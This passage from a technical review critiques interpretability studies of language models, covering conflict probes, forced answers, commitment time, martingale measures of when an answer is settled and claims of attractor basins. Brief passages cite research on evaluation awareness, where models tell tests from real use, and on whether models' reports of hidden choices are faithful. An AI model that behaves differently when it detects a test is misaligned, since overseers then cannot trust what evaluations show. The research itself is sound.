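The main control in the appendices is that the pattern recurs in all three models, which Tang and colleagues take as evidence that it isn't an artefact of the data. The recurrence makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but all three models received the same kinds of prompt and had the same labeller, so a shortcut that worked for the probe on one model would also work on the others. The appendices don't test the probe on an unfamiliar format or compare it with a classifier given only the text.

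Shortcuts of this kind can cause large errors. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions in standard benchmark formats from ordinary users' conversational requests. When Devbunova rewrote users' requests in benchmark formats, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced this to 7.2 percent, but the new probe may have learned to recognise its four data sources, because the prompts used to evaluate it came from the same sources. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied the same kind of probe and found that two directions built from different framings of a concept were far less aligned than two built from separate halves of the data under one framing.

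The same crossed design would suit context-memory conflicts. For each TruthfulQA question, researchers could write a list of true answers to match the false list, then rewrite both lists as continuous passages. They would train the probe on the lists and test it on the passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) ran a similar transfer test. Its conflict probe was trained on data for editing models' knowledge and, according to the paper, still worked well on retrieved documents, but it classified statements given to the model, not tokens the model generated. It would also help to compare the probe with simple baselines. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions with the same statistics as the trained ones.

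Ruling out that the probe is responding to wording is harder, because the text has to stay the same while the conflict changes. Researchers could do this by editing a model's weights so that its stored knowledge agrees with the false passage, as older experiments did to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could then feed the original and edited models the same prompt and the same finished trace, so that the text would be identical but only the original model would have a conflict. If the probe's readings at the conflict tokens stayed as high in the edited model, the probe had been detecting the text rather than the conflict. Editing an unrelated fact would show how much the readings change from altering the weights alone.

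## How to tell when the outcome is settled

Tang and colleagues' probe is meant to detect tokens at which a conflict is active. When it stops flagging tokens, the model may have settled on an answer or may still be able to go either way. Saying that a model has "decided" on Rome by the word "stands" can mean any of three things: a probe predicts Rome from the hidden state there better than chance, the model would answer Rome if someone stopped it and asked, or almost every likely continuation leads to Rome. The outcome is settled only in the third case, and testing for that requires a different kind of measurement.

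### Predicting an answer and forcing one

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open-weight models. In the first, a probe used the hidden states up to a chosen point to predict which of four options the model would finally pick. In the second, the researchers forced an answer by cutting the reasoning at that point and prompting the model to choose. In the third, a separate language model judged from the visible text whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet.

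On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before it was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast was sharper in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. A question about where a famous tower stands is closer to the recall questions, so its answer may be predictable early too. The successful probe combined hidden states from many tokens. Linear probes on one token did little better than chance, so the failure of a single-token probe is weak evidence that a model is undecided.

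In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. That average includes tool-selection tasks, where the answer hardly ever changed. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models also made about three switches per trace that soon reversed, which the researchers treated as noise.

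The title claims more than this evidence shows. A forced answer shows the answer the model would give at that point, and the experiment tracked that answer through only one trace per question. If the model had sampled different words after the tenth sentence, it might have reached a different answer.

Forced answers can also stay the same for a long time and then change. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, forced an answer every 64 tokens while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked through 500 mathematics problems, three times each. In 736 of the 1,500 runs, consecutive forced answers matched at some point, but the model later changed its answer. Of those runs, 84 percent ended with the correct answer. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46.

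The wording of the interruption also affected the answers. Across two models and three sets of problems, Mo and colleagues stopped the same text at the same point and asked for the answer in two ways. The two answers differed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16 percent of the time in the final third. An early forced answer therefore depends partly on how it is requested. This is likely in mathematics, where the model can't know the result before it has done the working, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning on only 67 percent of test questions.

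### Commitment time

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, replaced the single forced answer with a score at every token. For each possible answer $a$, they listed the phrases that express it, such as "Verdict: yes", and added up the probabilities that the model gives those phrases as the next thing it writes:

$$S(a \mid y_{1:t}) = \log \sum_{\text{phrases for } a} p(\text{phrase} \mid y_{1:t})$$

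Here $y_{1:t}$ is the text generated so far, and every probability also depends on the prompt. The score difference is

$$\delta_t = S(\text{yes} \mid y_{1:t}) - S(\text{no} \mid y_{1:t})$$

A positive $\delta_t$ favours yes. A value of 2 gives yes 88 percent of the probability that the two answers share.

The commitment time is the first step before the answer appears in the text at which the score difference favours the model's eventual answer by at least a chosen margin $\gamma$, and after which no step before the answer favours the other side. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the answer.

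Suppose $\delta$ is 0.4, −0.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.8 over five steps, the margin is $\gamma = 1$, and the model writes "yes" at step 6. The difference favours "yes" at step 1 but is below the margin, and it turns negative at step 2. It favours "yes" from step 3 onward, but 0.9 is still below the margin, so the model commits at step 4, with a lead of two tokens.

The margin applies only at the commitment step. If the fifth value were 0.1, the commitment time would still be step 4, even though the two answers would be almost tied. If it were −0.1, the series would have no commitment time, because its last value before the answer would favour "no".

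Zhang and colleagues tested only yes/no answers, so $\delta$ would have to be adapted for a context-memory conflict. Rome, the answer in the context, would replace yes, and Paris, the stored answer, would replace no. A researcher would have to list phrases for each city and score each phrase as a whole, because two answers can share their first token. $\delta$ would still compare only these two cities, so it would not measure support for a third answer such as Milan. Finding where the answer appears is also harder. A model can write "The passage says Rome, but the tower is in Paris", and a program that looks for the first city would record Rome instead of Paris.

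### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with greedy decoding and $\gamma = 2$. In three of the four tasks, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. In the fourth, it had to say whether one sum was larger than another. The researchers later repeated all four tasks with stricter templates.

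| Task | Runs | Mean position of answer (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even sum, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Larger sum | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The last column comes from the repeat with stricter templates, and the other figures come from the main experiments. By definition, a commitment time has to fall before the answer, so every run that has one has a lead of at least one token. This guarantees the positive lead that Zhang and colleagues emphasise in every task. The size of the lead is more informative, and it varies a great deal with the template.

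In the basic even-sum template, about four tokens separate the word "even" or "odd" from the verdict. With stricter templates, the scores settled an average of 3.5 tokens before the verdict. If those templates kept the same lines, the scores may often have settled only after the text had already said "even" or "odd". The larger-sum task is better evidence of early commitment because, in the main experiments, its scores settled after about five tokens on average, before the model could have written out both sums. A rough estimate is often enough to tell which sum is larger, but whether a sum is even depends on exact digits.

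Commitment time can only be determined in hindsight, so the researchers also tried a rule that uses only the text so far and stops when $\delta$ has a magnitude of at least 2 and its last three signs agree. The answer favoured at that point matched the final answer 95 percent of the time in the larger-sum task, but only 51 to 52 percent in the even-sum tasks, which is close to chance. Rules tuned on other runs were right 90 to 100 percent of the time with the stricter templates, but in the even-sum tasks they did not stop until the response was at least 65 percent complete.

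Like a forced answer, $\delta$ describes what the model would write if it skipped the remaining lines and gave its verdict. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that the model will end with the favoured answer 88 percent of the time.

The scores follow the model's eventual answer rather than the truth, which suits a study of conflict, where the context answer may be false. In the larger-sum task, eight runs that ended in a wrong answer also had a commitment time. Evidence that the scores influence the answer is much weaker. The strongest steering of the hidden state moved $\delta$ by 0.12 on average, compared with its typical size of 2.6, and changed none of the final answers the researchers checked.

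### Why repeating greedy decoding proves nothing

Cutting a finished answer after each token and letting the model continue with greedy decoding does not show when the outcome was settled. The same text always produces the same hidden states and the same most probable next token, so each restart reproduces the original answer. Zhang and colleagues call this result a tautology. If the original answer was Rome, even a restart from an empty answer ends in Rome, though sampling from that point might give Paris 45 percent of the time.

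The warning applies to restarts that leave the text unchanged. A forced answer adds a request to the text, so it may not match the ending. Reading $\delta$ also avoids the problem, because it uses the probabilities of both answers. But Zhang and colleagues measured $\delta$ along a single greedy run for each prompt, so their measurements can't show where the other likely continuations would have led.

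### The chance of ending in the context answer

Sampling makes it possible to ask about those continuations directly. Let $M_t$ be the probability, given the text so far, that sampling the rest will end in the context answer:

$$M_t = P(\text{context answer} \mid y_{1:t})$$

Once the answer is complete, $M_t$ is 1 if the answer is Rome and 0 if it is anything else, including Milan. Its earlier values depend on the decoding rule. Under greedy decoding it is 0 or 1 from the start, which restates the earlier tautology.

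The expected next value of $M_t$ equals its present value. If $p(w \mid y_{1:t})$ is the probability of sampling $w$ as the next token, and $M_{t+1}(w)$ is the chance of the context answer once $w$ is in the text, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}] = \sum_w p(w \mid y_{1:t})\,M_{t+1}(w) = M_t$$

The sum covers every way to reach the context answer, grouped by the next token, so it equals the chance of reaching that answer before the model generates that token. A process with this property is a martingale, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes as the model of a fair game. Individual tokens can move $M_t$ up or down, but its expected change given the text so far is zero.

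This gives "settled" a usable meaning. Suppose $M_t$ is 0.95. Runs in which it later falls to 0.5 or below end in a different answer at least half the time. Only 5 percent of all runs from this point end in a different answer, so $M_t$ can fall that far in at most 10 percent of them. A high $M_t$ therefore limits how often later reversals can happen, while a high $\delta_t$ does not, as the stopping rule in the even-sum tasks showed.

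### Dividing the uncertainty among the steps

The product $M_t(1-M_t)$ measures how uncertain the outcome still is. It is largest, 0.25, when $M_t$ is 0.5, and zero when the outcome is certain. The expected fall in this uncertainty at one step is

$$M_t(1-M_t) - \mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}(1-M_{t+1})] = \mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}^2] - M_t^2 = \mathbb{E}[(M_{t+1}-M_t)^2]$$

where the expectations are over the next token. Both equalities hold because the expected value of $M_{t+1}$ is $M_t$. No uncertainty remains after the last step $T$, so adding up all the steps gives

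$$M_0(1-M_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - M_{t-1})^2\big]$$

Each step accounts for an expected share of the initial uncertainty, and the shares add up to all of it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use the same equality in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally.

Suppose the model can open its answer in two ways, with these invented probabilities:

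| Opening | Chance of this opening | Chance of context answer after it | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the passage | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Although the passage says | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |

Before the model writes anything,

$$M_0 = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

and the uncertainty is $0.61 \times 0.39 = 0.2379$. After the opening, the expected uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.0475 + 0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.0645$. The opening therefore resolves 0.1734 of the original 0.2379, or about 73 percent. If the first word fixes the rest of the opening, that whole share belongs to the first token, several words before any city appears.

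Later steps account for the remaining 27 percent. For example, a model that starts "Although the passage says" may go on "little about the tower's height, it does place it in Rome". These shares are averages over many sampled runs, but in a run that opens with "Although", $M_t$ drops from 0.61 to 0.10, and the square of that change, 0.26, is larger than the average total uncertainty.

A decision can also have no main step. If $M_t$ starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.05 at each token, it takes 100 tokens on average to reach 0 or 1. Each move accounts for 1 percent of the initial uncertainty. A researcher could identify the token at which $M_t$ first passed 0.95, but that token would have contributed no more than the others.

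### Measuring it by sampling many endings

$M_t$ can be estimated by stopping at a token, sampling many endings from there, and counting how many give the context answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's text this way in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tracking the probability of every final answer. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most common until the 34th token, when nearly all endings switched to Mia Sara. The outcome sometimes changed at tokens as minor as punctuation marks.

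Small samples make such changes look more common than they are. An estimate of $M_t$ near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 endings per token and 0.035 with 200. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 endings for each reasonably likely next token, at every token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. They did the same at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The probabilities of the final answers mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at a few points. Most of the smaller jumps seen with fewer samples were noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The endings were fairly short and both models have 8 billion parameters, so longer answers or larger models could behave differently.

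The same noise would distort an estimate of how much each step resolves. Near 0.5, with 20 independent endings at each token, noise alone adds about 0.025 to the average squared change between neighbouring estimates. Over 100 tokens, it adds 2.5, ten times the largest possible true total. Even with 1,000 endings per token, it would add 0.05 over those 100 tokens, so researchers need to subtract the noise before they compare steps. The calculation also requires sampled runs. Bigelow and colleagues measured along greedy answers, which show where the outcome changes on that path but not how much each step resolves on average.

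Uncertainty about the next word can't replace this measurement. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that methods based on such uncertainty often flag places where the candidates mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". A model may give similar probabilities to "stands" and "is located" even though the choice doesn't affect whether it names Rome.

The timing of an edit may matter too. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that a model's uncertainty at a token correlates with how easily researchers can steer it at that token by changing its activations. If this holds for context-memory conflict, an edit should work best before the opening tokens have resolved most of the uncertainty.

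### When runs differ only through sampling

Suppose two runs start from the same prompt. One begins "According to the passage" and answers Rome, while the other begins "Although the passage says" and answers Paris. Before the first token, both runs had the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so they had the same $M_0$ of 0.61 and neither was more inclined to trust the passage. Sampling different first tokens led to the different answers.

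*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested this kind of inference with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked what it had chosen, each model gave answers spread over the ten options. The text before that question was identical in every run, so the model could not have held a different choice in each run. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models assigned about 99.9 percent of the answer probability to it. When Shkolnikov sampled an option and added it to the text, the models' later answers favoured that option in about 99 percent of cases.

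The models could evidently keep a choice once it was in the text, but their later reports were not evidence that the choice had existed before then. Likewise, if sampling determined how an answer began, the model's explanation of why it trusted the passage may do no more than fit the words already written.

Some outcomes are nearly settled before the model writes its first word. If a prompt gives an $M_0$ of 0.99, the outcome is nearly settled at that point, and in the same way for every run. $M_0$ also limits how accurate a probe can be. A probe at the last prompt token has to make the same prediction for every run of a prompt, so when $M_0$ is 0.61, it can be right at most 61 percent of the time on average. If a probe reaches 95 percent accuracy on freshly sampled runs of many new prompts, the more likely outcome at those points must have an average probability of at least 0.95. The same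 accuracy on greedy runs would show only that a predetermined ending can be read from the hidden state.

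## Whether generation falls into one of two stable states

A run that has a 95 percent chance of ending with the answer "Rome" seldom switches to the other answer. One proposed explanation is that the model's hidden states fall into one of two basins, as a ball on an uneven surface rolls into one of two hollows. The bottom of each hollow is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there.

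A rule for a single number shows what this involves. Let $x$ be the leaning, positive for Rome and negative for Paris, and suppose that each step changes it to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t - 0.5x_t^3$$

A leaning that starts at 0.2 moves through 0.30, 0.43, 0.61 and 0.80 toward 1. One that starts at 0.6 also approaches 1, so nearby states converge. Small disturbances die out, since the effect of a push from 0.94 back to 0.80 disappears within a few steps. A push from 0.2 to −0.1, however, crosses a boundary at zero, and the leaning then moves to −1.

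A run that stays on one side is not, by itself, evidence of an attractor. Under the simpler rule $x_{t+1} = x_t$, a run that starts on Rome's side also stays there, even though nothing pulls it toward a particular value and any perturbation to $x$ persists.

It isn't obvious what counts as a transformer's "state". *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes a path up through the layers from a path across generation steps. Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes from layer to layer, and the path ends after a few dozen layers. Across generation steps, the weights stay the same but the text grows. The paper also notes that normalisation keeps hidden states bounded while attention can amplify small disturbances, so bounded states need not converge.

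The growing text also makes it harder to tell whether generation has settled into a stable state. In the brain models reviewed in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), positive feedback among many neurons stabilises a state. A language model can stay consistent without such feedback because its own words remain in the input. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) therefore warns that claims about basins of attraction are more fragile for language models than for systems whose rule for moving from one state to the next is specified directly.

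### Facts installed by small adapters

The most direct application to context-memory conflict comes from Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 1,600 invented facts, each linking a name such as E000836 to a random five-digit code, so they knew exactly what the model had stored. They stored the facts in LoRA adapters, small trained matrices added to the model's original weights, which stay fixed.

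They placed the adapters in different parts of the network and trained them with either a single question template or 53 varied ones. Then they put a code in the prompt and asked for it. In a conflict, the code in the prompt differed from the one the adapter had stored. The table gives percentages.

| Adapter placed in | One template: reads a code from the prompt | One template: gives the prompt's code in a conflict | 53 templates: recalls the stored code | 53 templates: reads a code from the prompt |
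|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries and keys | 99.5 | 99.5 | 12 | 95 |
| Attention values | 92.0 | 87.5 | 53 | 53 |
| MLP blocks | 39.0 | 59.0 | 100 | 0 |
| All of these | 30.0 | 40.5 | 100 | 0 |

After training on one template, the model recalled every stored code when the question used the exact training format, and none when the wording changed. It never gave the stored code when the prompt contained a conflicting one. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a shallow basin that works only in the training format. After training on 53 templates, the MLP adapter recalled the codes in any format, but the model could no longer read a code from the prompt. They attribute this to a deep basin that overrides the context.

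The failures in the one-template runs look more like general damage than competition between two answers. With the MLP adapter, the model read the prompt's code 39 percent of the time for names with no stored code and 59 percent of the time for names with a conflicting stored code. If a stored code pulled the model away from the prompt, the second figure should be lower.

The main result on conflict comes from the 53-template adapters. The first digit matched the stored code about 77 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit. Meanwhile, the entropy of the digit probabilities

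$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log_2 p_d$$

stayed flat. The model was giving wrong digits as confidently as right ones, so its output gave no warning that recall was failing.

"Flat" here means only that entropy didn't rise from digit to digit. In a separate comparison, entropy at the first digit was higher under conflict, averaging 0.111 in 50 trials, compared with 0.000 in 200 trials of ordinary recall. Even 0.111 is low, since ten equally likely digits would give 3.32, but a monitor could use the difference. The same comparison lists 32 percent of the conflict answers as correct. This doesn't fit the last-digit result, because a whole code can't be right more often than its last digit. Either the two results come from different setups or they score answers differently.

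It is also unclear whether the prompt's code competed with the stored one, because these adapters left the model unable to read a code from the prompt. Any unfamiliar text before the question might disrupt recall. Testing the model with the stored code in the prompt, or with an irrelevant number of the same length, would show whether the contradiction mattered.

### Following the codes digit by digit

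Liang and colleagues also mapped the leaning at all 36 layers for each of the five digits, averaging over 30 conflict trials. They compared each hidden state's distance from a memory run with its distance from a context run:

$$D = \lVert h_{\text{conflict}} - h_{\text{memory}} \rVert - \lVert h_{\text{conflict}} - h_{\text{context}} \rVert$$

A negative $D$ means the state is closer to the memory run. For the one-template MLP adapter, $D$ was about −15 at the first digit and fell to −56 in late layers at the second, but reached +28 by the last two digits. The researchers conclude that the conflict develops over several steps and that its outcome can't be determined from $D$ at the first digit.

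The first-digit reading was a poor guide, but the later movement has a simpler explanation than an attractor. This adapter typically copied the first few digits correctly from the prompt, so by the fourth digit the conflict run and the context run had nearly the same text. That similarity alone would bring their hidden states together.

For the 53-template adapter, $D$ was between −120 and −150 in the late layers at every digit. The hidden states stayed much closer to the memory run than to the context run, although the model was increasingly failing to give the stored code. A bias in the measure could explain this. The researchers produced the context run with the adapter switched off, so any general change that the adapter makes to hidden states moves the conflict run away from the context run, whichever code the model is more likely to give.

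### Distance to the nearest stored fact

The proposed replacement for entropy is the geometric margin. For each stored fact $i$, the researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states from several wordings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. The margin of a new question $x$ is its distance from the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

At the first digit, the margin averaged 22 for stored facts, 102 for conflicts and 133 for names the model had never seen. The margin separated stored from unseen facts with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for entropy. But among conflict trials, it only weakly predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC below 0.75. In 96 percent of these trials, the nearest centre belonged to the right fact. Liang and colleagues say their account predicts this weakness, because a conflict unfolds over later steps.

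The margin shows whether a question resembles one that contributed to a centre, not whether states move toward that centre. Recall also doesn't seem to require the margin to separate stored names from unseen ones. When trained on one template, the MLP adapter still recalled all 1,600 codes in the training format, but the margin separated the two groups no better than chance (an AUC of 0.43).

To test ordinary knowledge, the researchers removed the adapters and asked the model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. The margin separated correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, averaging 45 for correct answers and 88 for wrong ones, while entropy reached an AUC of only 0.62. The researchers take this to confirm that basins are part of how pretrained models store facts.

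The design nearly guarantees this result. The researchers built a centre for each of the 149 correctly answered questions, using three wordings of that question, and built none for the other 47. Each correct question was therefore close to a centre made from its own wordings, while the nearest centre to each wrong one came from a different question. If they had picked 149 questions at random, labelled them "known" and built centres only for those, the margin would probably have separated them from the rest just as well.

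One of their own checks supports this reading. When the centres came only from questions about capitals, the margin's AUC fell to 0.53 for continents and 0.17 for languages, so wrong answers about languages were usually closer to a centre than right ones. A small network trained on the capitals questions to predict the margin did better, with 0.62 for continents and 1.00 for languages, but entropy also scored 1.00 for languages.

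### Do disturbances die out?

Two of the paper's analyses come closer to testing for attractors. In the first, the researchers added random noise to the input vectors at every digit and counted recall errors. With the 53-template MLP adapter, noise of 0.5 percent of a typical input vector's length caused no errors, but the error rate was about 6 percent at 1 percent noise and nearly 100 percent at 2 percent noise. The one-template adapter failed 91 percent of the time at 1 percent noise.

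This is more robust than it sounds, because the percentages apply to each of 2,048 coordinates. The total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ times its size in each coordinate, so 1 percent noise is nearly half as long as the input vector. But a correct answer doesn't show that the disturbance died out. The leading digit was ahead by about 17 logits in the undisturbed model, so a large disturbance could persist to the last layer without changing the answer. The test also contained no conflict. A better test would measure the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states at each later digit.

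The second analysis measured how each block in the original model responds to a small change in its input. The part of this response that stretches or shrinks disturbances was about 25 times stronger in MLP blocks than elsewhere, and the researchers conclude that MLP blocks create the basins. However, they measured strength as a sum of squares, which ignores sign. A block that responds to a disturbance $e$ by adding $-0.5e$ to the residual stream halves the disturbance, while one that adds $+0.5e$ increases it by half, but both have the same measured strength. The analysis therefore can't show that nearby states converge.

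### One prompt, two outcomes

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for two basins by sampling 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. Completions were classified as correct or hallucinated by whether they contained listed phrases. Of the 61 prompts, 27 split, meaning that they produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions.

The study is about hallucination, but its 14 false-premise prompts resemble a context-memory conflict. One begins "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and the model can accept the claim or correct it. The summary table lists 13 of the 14 prompts as split, but the full results show 12, because the prompt about the Great Wall of China produced only one hallucinated completion. Only 12 is consistent with the total of 27.

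Akarlar found that the correct and hallucinated runs had identical next-token probabilities before the first token, then differed sharply at the next step on 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar presents this as evidence that a run commits immediately to one basin. But runs with different first tokens have different inputs at the next step, so their hidden states and predictions have to diverge, even if both runs lead to the same answer.

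To test causation, Akarlar copied the hidden state at the first generated token from one run into another run of the same prompt. Copying from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in up to 87.5 percent of trials, with the peak at layer 20. Copying from a correct run into a hallucinated one produced a correct answer in up to 33.3 percent, with the peak at layer 24. Akarlar concludes that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

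Each of these figures is the highest among 28 layers and comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. The averages across layers were 68.5 and 16.0 percent. If every layer had those success rates, chance alone would make the best layer reach about 86 percent in one direction and 32 percent in the other, so the results are not evidence that layers 20 and 24 are special. The figures are also noisy, as the same patch at layer 20 caused hallucinations in 87.5 percent of trials in one experiment and 58.3 percent in another.

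### The missing baseline

The gap between 68.5 and 16.0 percent is too large to be noise, but the two rates need different baselines. Akarlar compares both with the share of fresh, unpatched samples that were correct, which was 10.4 percent. That is a reasonable baseline for correcting a hallucinated run. The relevant baseline for the opposite patch is how often a correct run turns wrong when it is cut off at the same token and the model continues without a patch. The paper doesn't report that rate.

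The rate could be high. Suppose 20 percent of runs open with word A and 40 percent of those end correctly, while 80 percent open with word B and only 3 percent of those do. Overall, 10.4 percent of runs are correct, as in Akarlar's baseline. Suppose we then cut finished runs after the first word and sample new endings, either keeping that word or replacing it with the first word of a run that had the other outcome.

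| Original run | First word | New ending correct | New ending wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct | From a wrong run | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| Wrong | Kept | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| Wrong | From a correct run | 31.5% | 68.5% |

In a model with invented probabilities and no attractor, replacing the first word turns 92 percent of correct runs wrong but only 31.5 percent of wrong runs correct. The asymmetry arises because wrong endings are more common. More than two-thirds of the correct runs turn wrong even when the first word stays the same. Akarlar's asymmetry could therefore appear without an attractor.

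The patch at layer 0 comes close to this imaginary word swap. All runs have the same prompt, so replacing the first token's state this early makes nearly everything in the layers above match the other run. This patch caused hallucinations in 66.7 percent of trials and corrections in 25.0 percent, both close to the averages for other layers. Some runs may also share their first word. The two Amazon completions shown in the paper both begin with "it". Their hidden states at that word must be identical, so a patch between them there would change nothing.

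Patching at four tokens instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5 percent to 33.3 percent. Akarlar takes this as a sign that patching at one token is too weak to move the model out of a deep basin. With 24 trials in each condition, the difference has a p-value of about 0.17 on Fisher's exact test. The rate would also be expected to rise without a basin, because patching at four tokens gives the model information about four tokens of the correct answer.

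In preliminary tests, Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden state, and the model rebuilt it within two or three steps. This is the study's closest evidence that disturbances die out. But the model still had access to the prompt and the words already written, so it could have computed the direction from them again.

Akarlar also trained a probe to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the model's hidden state before it generated any words. At layer 15, the predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the observed rates. Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, such as arithmetic and questions about invented people. Among the false-premise prompts alone, the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe could therefore distinguish false-premise prompts from other kinds without predicting which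 false premises the model was more likely to accept.

### Separation that depends on the task

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) tested whether hidden states for factual and hallucinated answers form separate groups. They averaged the states in each group and classified new examples by their relative distance from the two averages. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer. MuSiQue contains questions that require several reasoning steps, and HaluEval contains correct and hallucinated answers and summaries.

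| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| HaluEval questions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that questions with one right answer produce a clear basin, while the groups overlap in summaries and in questions about misconceptions. The small models fit this description, but in the two larger ones the groups separate better on the misconception questions (TruthfulQA) than on the questions with one right answer (HaluEval).

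Differences in the text can also separate the groups. The printed prompts for MuSiQue and the HaluEval questions already contain an answer, and the labels come from the datasets. If the model was reading supplied answers, a difference in their length or style would be enough to separate the groups. This explanation is more likely because the groups separate perfectly on MuSiQue at layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B, before the model has done much processing.

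The paper's theory defines a basin as a ball around a reference state $\mu^{l}$, the average hidden state for uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". Layers pull states toward the reference if

$$\lVert f_l(h) - \mu^{l+1} \rVert \le \alpha \lVert h - \mu^{l} \rVert, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

where $f_l$ is the effect of one layer. If this holds, a state that enters the ball stays inside it through later layers. But the proof that such basins emerge depends on choosing conditions that make $\alpha$ less than 1, and the paper doesn't show that real layers meet them. Another theorem puts a lower limit on how widely factual states spread compared with hallucinated ones, and this limit rises with the number of valid answers. The measurements go the other way. The ratio was as high as 10 for questions with one answer and between 1.0 and 1.5 for summaries, which have many.

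Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed hidden states toward the average hidden state for hallucinated answers during generation, and report that the probability of hallucination rose. They tested five prompts and estimated the probabilities with a classifier trained on the same kind of hidden states. The test therefore shows that the push moved states across the classifier's boundary, but not that the model itself has a boundary there.

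### Written words or stable states

A simpler account can explain most of these results. The words already written influence the words that follow. For example, the opening "Although the passage says" makes Paris a more likely answer. As more words favor the same answer, the outcome becomes harder to change. Akarlar acknowledges that the first token changes all later input, so the method measures the consequences of the split but not how it happens.

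Forcing a model to process particular words can't distinguish between the two accounts. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) makes a model process a correct and an incorrect one-word answer to the same query, then compares the two runs at every layer, which shows how a word changes the hidden states. But the text determines the hidden states of an unmodified model, so an experiment to distinguish the accounts has to keep the text the same and change only a hidden state.

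For the tower, researchers could do this in four steps:

1. Choose prompts whose sampled answers split between Rome and Paris, and give every run the same opening, "The tower stands in the centre of".
2. At "The", shift a middle-layer hidden state toward Rome or Paris by a range of amounts. Keep the edited key-value cache, and force the rest of the opening so that the text stays identical.
3. Measure the leaning at each later word, then sample a few hundred endings from each run.
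4. Repeat the experiment, but restore the original keys and values at "The" after three more words.

If the model has two stable states, small shifts in its leaning should shrink from word to word, while shifts past a certain boundary should move the leaning to a second value, where it stays. The same seven words would then support two lasting leanings. After step 4, a leaning past the boundary should return to full strength, because the later columns would sustain it without the original edit.

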